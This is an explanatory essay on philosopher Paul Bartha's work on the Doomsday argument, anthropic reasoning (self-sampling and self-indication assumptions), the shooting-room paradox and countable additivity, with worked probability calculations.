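# Paul Bartha on the Doomsday argument, anthropic probability and infinite stakes

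## Paul Bartha and the Doomsday argument

Paul Bartha is a philosopher at the University of British Columbia who works on probability, decision theory and reasoning by analogy. According to UBC's *Dr. Paul Bartha*, he earned a degree in mathematics at the University of Toronto and a doctorate in philosophy at Pittsburgh in 1994. His dissertation was on analogy in the sciences, as was much of his book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), which sets out a theory of when an argument from analogy makes its conclusion plausible. As he explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the features that the two cases share must be clearly connected, in the familiar case, to the further feature one hopes to carry over, and there must be no known difference that would break the connection in the new case. He therefore thinks that counting resemblances is not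 enough. For example, anyone who argues from life on Earth to life on Mars has to ask what life on Earth depends on and whether Mars lacks it.

Bartha's one-year term as president of the Canadian Philosophical Association ended in June 2026. In a radio interview later that month, which Guerrero (2026) published as *In Conversation with Dr. Paul Bartha*, he said that language models now do very well at analogies without using his theory or anything like it. He asked whether anyone still needs a philosophical theory of analogy. He answered that a model may produce good analogical arguments but will not explain what makes them good, though he said he might eventually concede the point.

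Bartha's best-known work on probability is a pair of papers he published with Christopher Hitchcock in 1999. *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (Bartha and Hitchcock 1999) replies to the Doomsday argument, and a companion paper offers a solution to the related shooting-room paradox. Bartha later wrote about Pascal's wager and precaution.

### The argument step by step

According to the Doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests. The argument starts from the fact that about 60 billion humans have lived so far. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's idea, published it in 1989 and later defended it in a book and more than a dozen papers, as Bostrom (2002) recounts in *The Doomsday Argument*.

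The argument is about credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow, for example, thinks a dry day more likely than a wet one. A person's prior is their credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their credence afterwards.

Monton (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, sets out the argument with two hypotheses, following an example of Bostrom's. On Doom sooner, a total of 200 billion humans will ever have lived. On Doom later, the total is 200 trillion, which would require a very long future and perhaps colonies on other planets. One sets the priors using ordinary evidence about threats to humanity, such as war, plague and asteroids, without considering one's own place in history. Monton's reasoner is an optimist and gives Doom sooner a prior of 5% and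 Doom later 95%.

The priors leave out the evidence of a person's birth rank, which is their place in the sequence of all humans ordered by birth. For people alive today, this rank is around 60 billion. It is not obvious that there is an answer to how probable such a rank is on each hypothesis, because no random process assigned the ranks.

Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, illustrates Carter and Leslie's reasoning with two urns, one holding ten balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other a million balls numbered 1 to a million. You don't know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left-hand urn and it is number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the ten-ball urn and one in a million from the million-ball urn, so if you began at even odds, you should now think it 100,000 to 1 that the left-hand urn is the ten-ball urn.

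Treating a birth rank like the number on a ball requires a further premise, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. It says that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from a set of observers, called one's reference class. Here the reference class contains every human who ever lives, past, present or future. Leslie's own principle is looser. He thinks that, lacking evidence to the contrary, one should regard one's position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". Both principles are rules about what to believe when one has no reason to think one's own place special, and neither requires that a lottery of souls ever took place. Most of the dispute about the argument is over whether to accept them in this setting.

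Under the self-sampling assumption, the probability of having one's actual birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on Doom sooner and 1 in 200 trillion on Doom later. The first probability is 1,000 times the second.

Bayes's theorem, which follows from the standard rules of probability, turns this ratio and the priors into posteriors. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

where P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. Writing R for the birth rank, we get

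P(Doom sooner | R) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The reasoner starts at 19 to 1 against Doom sooner. Learning their birth rank multiplies the odds in favour of Doom sooner by 1,000, which makes them 1,000 to 19, or about 53 to 1 in favour. The reasoner's credence has risen from 5% to 98%, although they have learned nothing new about asteroids or war.

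Many people object at this point that every birth rank is improbable, so having a particular one can hardly mean much. Bostrom answered in 1996 that the argument doesn't depend on the improbability of the exact rank. Suppose we ask only whether a person's rank falls within the first 200 billion. That is true of everyone under Doom sooner and of one person in a thousand under Doom later, so the ratio is again 1,000 to 1.

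He also takes from Leslie a thought experiment about a person in an isolation chamber who has forgotten their birth rank. Learning that their rank was above 200 billion would refute Doom sooner. A prior has to equal the average of the posteriors one might end up with, weighted by how likely each is, so if a high rank would lower the credence in Doom sooner, a low rank must raise it. This seems right for the person in the chamber, but real people have never been in one and have always known roughly when they live. Bostrom thinks that this makes no essential difference, because it doesn't matter when the evidence arrived as long as one has taken it fully into account.

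### Dates and priors

Neither Carter's reasoning nor Leslie's gives a date for human extinction, because the hypotheses are about numbers of births, and converting births into years requires a population forecast. On Monton's version of Doom sooner, 140 billion births are still to come. Bostrom considers a future in which the population levels out at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years. That would mean 150 million births a year, so the remaining 140 billion would take a little over 900 years. With a tenth of that population, they would take more than 9,000 years.

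The posterior also depends heavily on the prior. In Monton's example, a prior credence of 50% in Doom sooner rises to 99.9%, but 1 in 1,000 rises to 50%, and 1 in 10,000 to about 9%. Leslie stressed that he was arguing only for a shift in probability, and that a person who was extremely confident of a long future might remain fairly confident. He also didn't think the shift was a reason for despair. Nuclear disarmament or better monitoring for meteors would lower the prior for Doom sooner, and so the posterior, and Leslie hoped that people who took the argument seriously would work harder on such measures.

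The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that does without priors. Gott assumes that we observe a thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so with 95% probability its remaining time is between 1/39 and 39 times its age. With 60 billion human births so far, the same reasoning gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion still to come. In 2002 Bostrom objected with the example of a terrorist who has explosives in a truck and means to blow up Stonehenge tonight. It would be silly for the terrorist to forecast Stonehenge's future from its age. We also know a fair amount about the threats to humanity, and the Carter–Leslie version can at least include that knowledge in its prior.

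Two hypotheses may not be enough to assess the Doomsday argument. In *Reasoning about doom*, Wolfgang Schwarz spreads the prior evenly over every possible total from 1 human to 10¹⁰⁰, then updates on a birth rank of about 50 billion. The posterior probability of each remaining total is inversely proportional to its size, so a total of 100 billion is 1,000 times as probable as a total of 100 trillion, as the Doomsday argument would suggest. But there are vastly more large totals than small ones, so the probability that humanity stops short of 100 billion is only about 1 in 300. That is an enormous increase from the prior of around 1 in 10⁸⁹, but a probability that low would alarm few people.

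I would not call the example a refutation of Leslie, because it starts from a strange prior. It spreads probability evenly over populations up to 10¹⁰⁰, which makes an astronomical population almost certain before any evidence is considered.

It does show that a very large shift can leave doom unlikely, and that the 98% in Monton's example depends a good deal on the choice of two hypotheses and a prior as high as 5%.

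### Reference classes and known chances

The choice of reference class matters because the ratio of 1,000 to 1 comes from counting the members of that class on each hypothesis. If the class contains only people alive this century, it is the same size under Doom sooner and Doom later, and there is no shift. If it also includes enough observers on other planets, the difference between 200 billion humans and 200 trillion hardly changes the total, and the shift approaches zero. The self-sampling assumption alone does not determine which class to use, and Bostrom listed this in 1996 among the argument's main unsolved problems.

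A different difficulty arises when the prior comes from a known objective chance, such as the chance that a fair coin lands heads. The philosopher David Lewis held that credence should match known chance, a rule he called the Principal Principle. If all you know is that somebody has tossed a fair coin, your credence in heads should be one half. The rule has an exception for information that bears on the outcome other than through its chance, which Lewis called inadmissible evidence. For example, once you have seen the coin lying tails up, your credence in heads should no longer be one half.

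In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) considers a case in which humanity has a known 1/2 chance of dying out after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance of lasting until there have been 100 quadrillion. Someone then learns that they are the 70 billionth person. By Doomsday reasoning, the odds on early extinction should rise from even to a million to one. Yet it is hard to see how a birth rank, which is the same whichever way things turn out later, could be evidence of the outcome in the way that seeing how a coin landed is. Thomas concludes that the person's credence in early extinction should be one half after they learn their rank. This implies that they should have been almost certain of the long future before learning it.

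Carter and Leslie, by contrast, apply the ordinary priors to a person who does not yet know their rank, like the one in the isolation chamber. Learning the rank can raise the posterior to 98% only because they apply the priors at that point. Bartha and Hitchcock accept that learning the rank raises the posterior, but they reply that the person in the chamber already has one relevant piece of evidence, their own existence, which favours Doom later.

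## One's own existence as evidence: Bartha and Hitchcock's reply

Bartha and Hitchcock argue that your existence is evidence for Doom later, because more people get to exist if humanity lasts longer. In simple cases, this exactly cancels the shift towards Doom sooner that comes from your birth rank, so you can't infer anything about when humanity will end from the fact that you exist now.

### Evidence one has always had

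Treating your own existence as evidence is awkward because you have never been without that evidence. If you are already certain of some evidence E, then P(E) = 1 and P(H | E) = P(H) for every hypothesis H, so updating on E changes nothing. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and it comes up in ordinary science. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it in 1915, yet physicists still took the anomaly as strong support for the theory.

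Colin Howson and Peter Urbach defended one remedy in a textbook that Bartha and Hitchcock cite. It is to ask how probable H would have been if you hadn't known E. Here that means asking what your credence in Doom sooner would be if you didn't know that you existed. Since nobody has ever been in that position, Bartha and Hitchcock tell what they call a "just-so story", which Thomas recounts. The story starts with a fixed stock of possible people. Each hypothesis about humanity's future specifies how many of them become actual, and a random draw determines which ones.

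In Monton's example, Doom sooner starts with a credence of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Doom later has a thousand times as many people, so it makes any given member of the stock of possible people a thousand times as likely to become actual. Learning that you exist should therefore lower the odds on Doom sooner to 1 to 19,000, a credence of about 0.005%. You then learn that you are roughly the 60 billionth human, which is a thousand times as probable on Doom sooner as on Doom later. This returns the odds to 1 to 19 and the credence to 5%.

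The size of the population drops out of the algebra. Let M be the number of possible people in the stock, N the number who ever live according to hypothesis H, and r your birth rank, where r is no larger than N. Then

P(you exist | H) = N/M

P(your rank is r | you exist, H) = 1/N

P(you exist with rank r | H) = N/M × 1/N = 1/M

M is the same under every hypothesis, so the evidence is equally probable under each and their relative odds do not change. Put another way, every human history that is long enough has exactly one 60 billionth person. A birth rank of 60 billion rules out any total below 60 billion, but neither Doom sooner nor Doom later has a total that small.

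Bartha and Hitchcock were not the first to notice this. Bostrom (2002) says in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that Dennis Dieks made a similar objection in 1992, though not very transparently, and that three physicists first showed that the cancellation is exact. Bostrom thinks Bartha and Hitchcock found it independently, which fits their reference list, where neither earlier work appears.

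The physicists Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, compare human histories to two roads with different numbers of houses. Suppose one road has 10 houses and the other has 1,000. If you pick a house at random from all 1,010, it is probably on the long road. If you then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the odds become even, because each road has one seventh house. If you had instead chosen the road by tossing a coin, the odds would have been even from the start.

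Kopf and colleagues, who don't claim to have refuted the Doomsday argument outright, distinguish the probability that a human history contains N people from the probability that you find yourself in a history of N people. If the 5% is a probability of the second kind, it already takes your existence into account, and Carter and Leslie are right to multiply the odds by a thousand. If it is of the first kind, the Doomsday shift only cancels the effect of taking your existence into account. Estimates of the danger from war or asteroids seem to me to be of the first kind, since nobody making them asks whether they would have been born.

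The calculation gets harder when there is no limit to how many people there could be, because the standard rules of probability do not allow a fair draw from an infinite stock. The probabilities of picking each possible person should add up to one, but they add up to infinity if each person has the same positive probability, and to zero if each has probability zero. Countable additivity is the axiom that requires adding them this way. For more complex cases, Bartha and Hitchcock suggest giving up this axiom and using a non-standard measure, which can assign infinitesimal probabilities, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number.

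### Possible people

This reply relies on what Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption, the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The cancellation is exact only if the boost is proportional, so that a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the credence, other things being equal.

In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum (2000) defends the premise with a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also discussed. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to Leslie and Bostrom, your probability for heads should be 50% before you see the room number and 99% afterward. Olum thinks it should start at 1%, because tails creates a hundred times as many people,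 and rise to 50%.

If God had created both groups, all three would agree that, before seeing your room number, you should think you are probably in the larger one. They disagree about whether to treat merely possible people the same as actual people.

Olum then describes two experiments that he thinks everyone can agree on. Both begin with a large pool of volunteers in separate waiting rooms. In the first, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks ten people at random if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If she picks you, that is strong evidence for tails, and a low room number then brings you back to even odds. In the second, she has promised to include you whatever happens, so being picked is no evidence about the coin, and a low room number makes heads 99% likely.

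He thinks existing is like being drawn at random. Everyone God creates can reason in the same way, but if a thousand people have been chosen, at most ten of them can have been promised existence. The Doomsday argument requires you to suppose that your own existence was guaranteed while nearly everyone else's depended on the coin.

Bostrom objects that you couldn't have found out that you did *not* exist. He would accept the self-indication assumption if a messenger had picked a possible observer at random, checked whether that observer existed, and reported back, since the answer could have been no.

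I don't think this is enough. Suppose that the volunteers in Olum's pool are under anaesthetic and that only those picked ever wake. Nobody can then observe that they were left out, but waking up is still evidence for tails. Leslie has a better objection, which is that there is no pool of possible people, because unlike the volunteers they didn't exist before the draw. He thought it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied".

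Olum also has an argument that doesn't need a pool. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion people if it lands tails and some smaller number if it lands heads. Now imagine that smaller number shrinking to zero. On Leslie and Bostrom's view, your initial credence in heads stays at one half down to a single person, then drops to zero when there is nobody. With self-indication, it falls smoothly to zero. This seems to me an advantage, though someone who thinks the difference between one observer and none is special won't be persuaded.

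### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known case against the self-indication assumption is set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the candidates for a theory of everything to two, which they find equally plausible. One theory says the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other says a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. People in this story don't know their birth ranks among all observers in the universe, so no Doomsday shift cancels the boost that the assumption gives to the theory with more observers.

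The problem is worse when one of the possible universes is infinite. If a finite and an infinite universe both start with positive probability, self-indication makes you certain that the universe is infinite. Bostrom thinks you shouldn't be able to settle this just by noticing that you exist.

Olum replies that the philosopher is right if the theories really were equally likely before anyone counted observers, but perhaps they weren't. If a crank claimed that every planet has an absurdly large number of copies on "other planes", the self-indication assumption would make the theory nearly certain unless its prior were absurdly small. Olum suggests that a theory's prior might fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, much as you trust a stranger less the more money they promise to pay you tomorrow for a dollar today.

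This discount would block the philosopher's conclusion, but it could undermine Olum's own case. If it also applied to the length of human history, the initial odds of Doom later would be a thousand times lower. The evidence of one's existence would cancel that reduction, and the evidence of one's birth rank would then restore it. Olum would therefore need a reason to discount large universes but not long futures. There may be one, since the length of our future depends on events within a universe whose laws we already accept, but his case would then depend heavily on this distinction.

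Monton, by contrast, points out that the Doomsday argument doesn't need birth ranks. Any property will do if you know you have it and the same number of people have it on both hypotheses. His example is being alone in 1423 Patterson Office Tower in Lexington, Kentucky, for one minute on August 15, 2001. The probability of being that person is one divided by the number of observers, just like the probability of having a particular rank. If the physicists' two theories give the same number of observers in some region, then finding yourself there favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one, and the philosopher returns to even odds.

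I think this works only if the larger universe doesn't also contain more people just like you. If it has a trillion times as many people who seem to be alone in an office in Kentucky, with all of your memories, you can't tell from anything you observe that you are the one on this Earth, and the boost remains.

Recent work has not settled the matter. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the Doomsday shift and reject the boost. Their reasoner, Alice, multiplies two probabilities: that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that she is the one selected from everybody who exists. Her memories include her birth rank, so she can occupy only one place in history, and a longer future doesn't make her existence more likely. The selection step contributes 1/N, where N is the number of people who ever exist, and this favours smaller populations.

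They justify the selection step by showing what happens without it. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows nothing about astronomy. Her prior for how often life arises on suitable planets is spread evenly over orders of magnitude. Without the selection step, her existence alone would make her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand. With it, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer.

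Brewer and colleagues compare their method to running a simulation that returns the details of one randomly chosen inhabitant, if there are any. Such a simulation gives exactly one report whether it produces ten people or a thousand, so it is rather like Olum's experiment with the promise. Anyone who thinks existence is more like the random draw will reject the comparison.

Philosophers also dispute whether to spread credence evenly across the people one might be. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) consider giving up the even spread because of Boltzmann brains, observers that random fluctuations would assemble with false memories. If there are enough of them, an even spread makes it likely that you are one. But Dogramaci and colleagues find that favouring some positions over others leads to puzzles about deferring to known chances.

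Kopf and colleagues show that the cancellation still holds if some birth ranks are more probable than others, as long as your chance of occupying a given rank doesn't depend on how many people come later.

### Reaching the same answer through chance

Thomas agrees with Bartha and Hitchcock about what credences a person should end up with, but not about the argument for them. He doubts that the just-so story, in which a random draw chooses who will exist, helps even if it is true. I might still be able to know without any evidence that I exist, in which case my existence can't shift my credences.

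He starts instead from the Principal Principle, which he thinks applies when your evidence picks out exactly one person at one time in each way the world might be. Your evidence does that once you know your birth rank, so your credence in early extinction should then equal its chance.

Thomas applies the same rule to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and a fair coin determines how often she will wake. On heads she wakes on Monday only. On tails she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. If she learns that it is Monday, her evidence fits one moment on heads and one on tails, so her credence in heads should be one half. The same would be true if she learned that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. So before she learns either, the three possible wakings must be equally likely, and her credence in heads should be one third.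 This favours tails because it has more wakings, much as self-indication favours hypotheses with more observers, but Thomas doesn't need to treat existence as evidence.

Thomas acknowledges that his approach has limits. It applies to objective chances, and the presumptuous philosopher's two theories may not have any, because they are rival accounts of the laws of nature. Also, suppose the long future consists of a million separate groups, each a copy of the people who would have lived in the short one. You can't tell from your evidence which copy you are, and his approach then implies that you should be extremely confident of the long future. Thomas accepts this consequence, though he finds it the least satisfying part of his view.

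Bartha has also written about Sleeping Beauty. Such cases seem to break two standard rules. Conditionalization requires that learning E move you to the credence you previously had conditional on E, and reflection requires that your credence now match what you expect it to be later. In *How to put self-locating information in its place*, Bartha (2006) argues that refined versions of both rules are compatible with beliefs about who or when one is, and that we need these rules to understand how such beliefs work as evidence. This matters for the reply to Carter and Leslie because both of its steps involve updating on facts about who or when one is.

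### Extinction risk

If the reply holds, your birth rank gives you no reason to change the estimate of extinction risk you formed from other evidence. That estimate need not be low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Individual experts' estimates range from 0% to almost 100%.

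Olum thinks a sensible forecast of how long humanity will last has two peaks. We may destroy ourselves fairly soon, now that we have the means and lack good safeguards, or we may get through this period and spread across the galaxy, after which we would probably last a very long time. The number of people who lived before we could destroy ourselves makes little difference to either outcome.

Some relatives of the Doomsday argument may survive the reply. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen considers one based on importance instead of birth rank. If humanity has a vast future and the present is a turning point, we are among the most important people who will ever live, which seems very unlikely in advance. We could avoid that conclusion by supposing that humanity won't outlast the present era. Mogensen argues that this version lacks the original's crucial flaw, but that we can instead doubt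 that we have so much influence.

The self-indication assumption can itself be bad news. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, combines it with the great filter, which is whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread visibly through space. We see no such civilisations, so at least one step must be very hard. That step could lie behind us, if life or intelligence almost never arises, or ahead of us, if civilisations at our stage nearly always perish.

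Suppose, for illustration, that if the filter is early, one civilisation reaches our stage and goes on to spread, and that if it is late, a thousand reach our stage and 999 of them die out. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a civilisation like ours has about a 50% chance of survival. Self-indication then favours the late filter by a thousand to one, because that hypothesis puts a thousand times as many people in our position, and the chance of survival falls to about 0.2%. Birth rank doesn't reverse this shift as it did before, because each of the thousand civilisations has its own 60 billionth member.

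Rejecting self-indication may not avoid the conclusion that more of the filter lies ahead than we would otherwise think. As the Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace* summarises her thesis, the self-sampling assumption also implies this.

Others accept the premise and look for a different explanation of the empty sky. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) proposes that a destructive "infection" suppresses observers who would otherwise crowd the universe. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues that a civilisation that survived could run huge numbers of simulations of people in our position, so self-indication may favour our being in a simulation over our being in one of many doomed civilisations.

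The just-so story gives no reason to count humans but not aliens, though some supporters of Bartha and Hitchcock's reply might prefer to. If a larger human population would have made your existence more likely, so would more civilisations with people like you in them.

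## Equal chances among infinitely many people: the shooting-room paradox

John Leslie devised the shooting room as a version of the Doomsday argument in which the population keeps growing. Bartha and Hitchcock use it in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999) to ask what happens when a person could occupy any of infinitely many places in a sequence and every place seems equally likely.

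In their version, an immortal executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two fair dice. If they come up double six, that person dies and the game ends. Otherwise the person leaves unharmed, and the executioner calls in nine new people, then 90, then 900, and so on, until a double six comes up and everyone in the room dies. The population is infinite, the room can expand to fit any group, and nobody enters twice.

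Each group has a 1/36 chance of dying. When the game ends, 90% of everyone who has entered will be in the room (or 100%, if it ends in the first round). These figures don't conflict, because a frequency has to match the chance in each case only if the cases are independent and the decision to stop doesn't depend on the results so far. Here everyone in the room shares one roll, and the game stops as soon as people die. Bartha and Hitchcock point out that drug trials have a similar problem, because researchers may be ethically required to continue treatments that seem to help and stop those that don't.

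The harder puzzle is about credences. George enters the room knowing the rules but not which round it is. By the Principal Principle, his credence that he will die should be 1/36. His mother, Tracy, also knows the rules and that George entered, and she then hears that the game has ended. Nine in ten of the people who entered are dead, and she seems to know nothing that sets George apart from the rest, so her credence that he died should be 0.9.

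The only thing Tracy knows that George doesn't is that the game has ended. But both were certain that it would, since the probability of rolling forever without a double six is zero. Learning something you already gave a probability of one shouldn't change your other credences, so it is hard to see how learning this could raise Tracy's credence from 1/36 to 0.9.

### If some places are likelier than others

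Bartha and Hitchcock suppose that everyone in the population has a secret place in the calling order that doesn't depend on how the dice land. As with the draw from an infinite stock of possible people, George can't have the same probability of being in each place if probability is countably additive. Almost all of the probability has to fall on some finite stretch of the order.

Suppose, for example, that George has a 1/2 chance of being first, a 1/4 chance of being second, a 1/8 chance of being third, and so on. Tracy then knows that he probably went in early, which sets him apart. If she heard that the game had lasted three rounds and taken in 100 people, she should put the probability that he died at only about 1 in 1,000, because he was almost certainly among the first ten.

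Bartha and Hitchcock prove that if Tracy hears only that the game has ended, her credence should be 1/36 whatever the prior. A shorter version of their proof goes as follows. Let qₙ be the probability that George's place puts him in the nth group. He enters only if the first n − 1 rolls all miss, which has probability (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹, and he then dies if the next roll is a double six. Adding up over all the groups,

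P(George enters) = Σ qₙ × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹

P(George enters and dies) = Σ qₙ × (35/36)ⁿ⁻¹ × 1/36

The second sum is 1/36 of the first, so the probability that George dies, given that he enters, is 1/36. An endless game still has probability zero after he enters, so hearing that the game has ended doesn't change his probability of dying.

This removes the disagreement, but Bartha and Hitchcock aren't satisfied with it. George and Tracy know nothing about the calling order, so it seems unreasonable to require them to think George is probably near the front.

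### If every place is equally likely

Equal chances cause no trouble in a finite game. Suppose the executioner stops after two rounds even if there has been no double six. Ten people are then enough, and George can have the same chance of being in each place. If the game were played 1,296 times (36 × 36) and double sixes came up exactly as often as expected, the results would be as follows.

| How the game ends | Games | People who enter | Deaths |
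|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Double six in round one | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Double six in round two | 35 | 350 | 315 |
| No double six | 1,225 | 12,250 | 0 |
| Total | 1,296 | 12,636 | 351 |

Of the 12,636 people who enter, 351 die, which is exactly 1 in 36, so George is right. But only 386 people enter games that end in a double six, and 351 of them die, or about 91%. This means Tracy is also right if she has heard that there was a double six.

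The news matters to Tracy because George's entering the room is evidence that his game has no double six. Before he enters, the probability of a double six in one of the two rounds is about 5.5%. Given that he enters, it is about 3.1%, because fewer people enter the room in games that end early.

This effect becomes much larger in longer games. With a limit of 100 rounds, there is a 94% chance of a double six at some point, but given that George enters, the chance is still only about 3.1%. The groups grow so fast that, over many repetitions, about 90% of all the people who entered would enter in the hundredth round, and 35 in 36 of those would survive. *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory* gives a similar explanation for a finite version in which a murderer may run out of people to kidnap.

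As the limit on the number of rounds rises, the probability of a double six approaches one before George enters, and 5/162 given that he enters. Tracy's credence after the news approaches 0.9. The two answers fit together, since

P(George dies | he enters) = 5/162 × 9/10 = 1/36

Bartha and Hitchcock want to show that the same figures hold in the original game, which has no limit.

### Infinitesimals and darts

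They use non-standard analysis, a branch of mathematics that extends the real numbers to include infinite and infinitesimal ones. Roughly speaking, the sequence 1, 2, 3, … stands for an infinite number, because its terms eventually exceed any ordinary number, and the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … stands for an infinitesimal. Multiplying the two sequences term by term gives 1, 1, 1, …, which stands for the number 1.

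If the population is an infinite number m of this kind, George can have probability 1/m of being in each place. The calculation for a game with a limit then works as before, even if the limit is an infinite number of rounds. Its results differ from 5/162, 1/36 and 0.9 by at most an infinitesimal.

This still isn't quite Leslie's game, because George could have an infinite place in the order, and a double six could come after infinitely many rounds. Once Bartha and Hitchcock remove these possibilities, the probability that George enters is no longer positive but either zero or undefined, depending on how one sets up the measure. The usual formula for the probability of A given B, which divides P(A and B) by P(B), then fails.

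They use a dartboard to explain how to avoid this problem. Suppose a dart is equally likely to hit any point on a square board. The probability that it lands exactly on the horizontal line across the middle is zero. But if it lands on that line, the probability that it is in the left half of the board should be 1/2. They justify this by thickening the line into a narrow strip, which has a positive area. Half of the strip is on the left, however thin the strip is.

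Bartha and Hitchcock treat the event that George enters in a similar way. They replace it with nearby events that do have positive probabilities, taken from games with an infinite limit. They then prove that the ratios they need are the same for every suitable limit, apart from infinitesimal differences.

The final probabilities are real numbers. Bartha and Hitchcock compare their use of infinitesimals to using imaginary numbers to prove a theorem about real ones, and say they aren't committed to infinitesimal degrees of belief. But the final measure is only finitely additive, which means probabilities add up as usual for finitely many mutually exclusive events but not always for infinitely many. Given that George enters, the game has zero probability of ending in any particular round, but a probability of 5/162 of ending in some round.

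When George enters the room, his probability that the game will end should fall from one to 5/162, so he should think it will probably go on forever. Ordinary updating can never lower a probability of one, but this drop is possible because he has learned something that had no positive probability beforehand.

### Leslie on determinism

Leslie thought the right answer depended on whether the dice are deterministic. If they are, he said, "you must expect disaster", because disaster comes to over 90% of the people who will ever have been in your situation. Bostrom noted in 1996 that Leslie also thought indeterminism greatly weakened the Doomsday argument. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), Leslie still held that a non-deterministic world might block the argument's most pessimistic conclusions.

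Bartha and Hitchcock agree that George's credence in his death should be 0.9 if he believes that the game will end. But determinism implies only that the outcome is already fixed, not that the game will end. Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, also thought that Leslie was wrong to attribute the difference to non-determinism, and regarded the game as an explicit counterexample to the Doomsday argument.

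### Reflection and the next roll

In *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room*, the mathematician McCutcheon (2018) tests the proposed solutions against the reflection principle, the rule that your credence now should match what you expect it to be later. A player breaks this rule if they now give their death a probability of 1/36 but are certain that the game will end and that they will then give it a probability of 0.9.

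Bartha and Hitchcock's first solution doesn't have this problem. If George's prior is countably additive, the credences he might have after learning how many people played average exactly 1/36. Their second solution also gives the right average credence that he will die, because George no longer expects the game to end.

However, McCutcheon finds a problem with the second solution when it is applied to the roll after George's. Suppose George wonders whether his group will survive and the next group will die. The dice are fair, so his credence in this should be 35/36 × 1/36, or about 2.7%. But in a long game that has ended, only 9% of the players were in the second-to-last group. The second solution therefore seems to give 5/162 × 9/100, which is 1/360, or about 0.28%. This would mean that if George's group survives, the next roll has only a 1 in 350 chance of being a double six.

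This is a serious objection. In a game with a limit, the low figure makes sense because George is probably in the last permitted round, so there may be no next roll. But in Leslie's game there is always a next roll if George's group survives. Bartha and Hitchcock use the known chance of a double six to get 1/36 for George's own roll, so they need a reason not to use it for the next roll.

The second solution can also break the reflection principle. Suppose George is about to learn which round he is in. Under this solution, he should think that the game will probably never end. But whichever round it is, only finitely many rolls have gone by, and once he learns the round he will again be certain that a double six is coming.

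McCutcheon objects to the first solution using Dutch books, sets of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee a loss. Suppose everyone in the population thinks they have a 1/2 chance of being first in the calling order. Each should then consider it a fair bet to win 50 cents if they are first and lose 50 cents if they aren't. If 1,000 people take the bet, at most one can win, so the group loses at least $499.

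No individual is sure to lose, so this doesn't show that any one person's credences are incoherent. McCutcheon argues that a group's losses still count against its members when they all have the same evidence. At the least, the example shows that it would be odd for everyone to think they are probably near the front. The abstract of McCutcheon's last version, from 2019, refers to "other vulnerabilities" and no longer mentions Dutch books.

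McCutcheon blames the paradox on the infinite expected number of players. If a group instead survives only on a double six, the expected number is about 1.35. In that game, players can think at the end that they are equally likely to have been in any of the places called, and their earlier credences will still match what they expected to believe later. With tenfold growth, the expected number of players is finite only if each group has less than a 10% chance of surviving.

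This diagnosis explains where the trouble comes from, but not what George should believe in Leslie's game. For any finite population, though, the game must eventually stop, and one can assign equal chances without giving up countable additivity.

### The de Finetti lottery

The second solution depends on whether it makes sense to give infinitely many places equal chances. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, considers this question using the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's example of a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number. De Finetti thought we should be free to regard all the tickets as equally likely to win, and he gave each a probability of zero.

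Bartha agrees that the tickets can be equally likely but denies that each has a probability of zero. If each did, you should be willing to accept, for every ticket, a bet that pays nothing if the ticket loses and costs you a dollar if it wins. Exactly one ticket will win, so you would be certain to lose a dollar.

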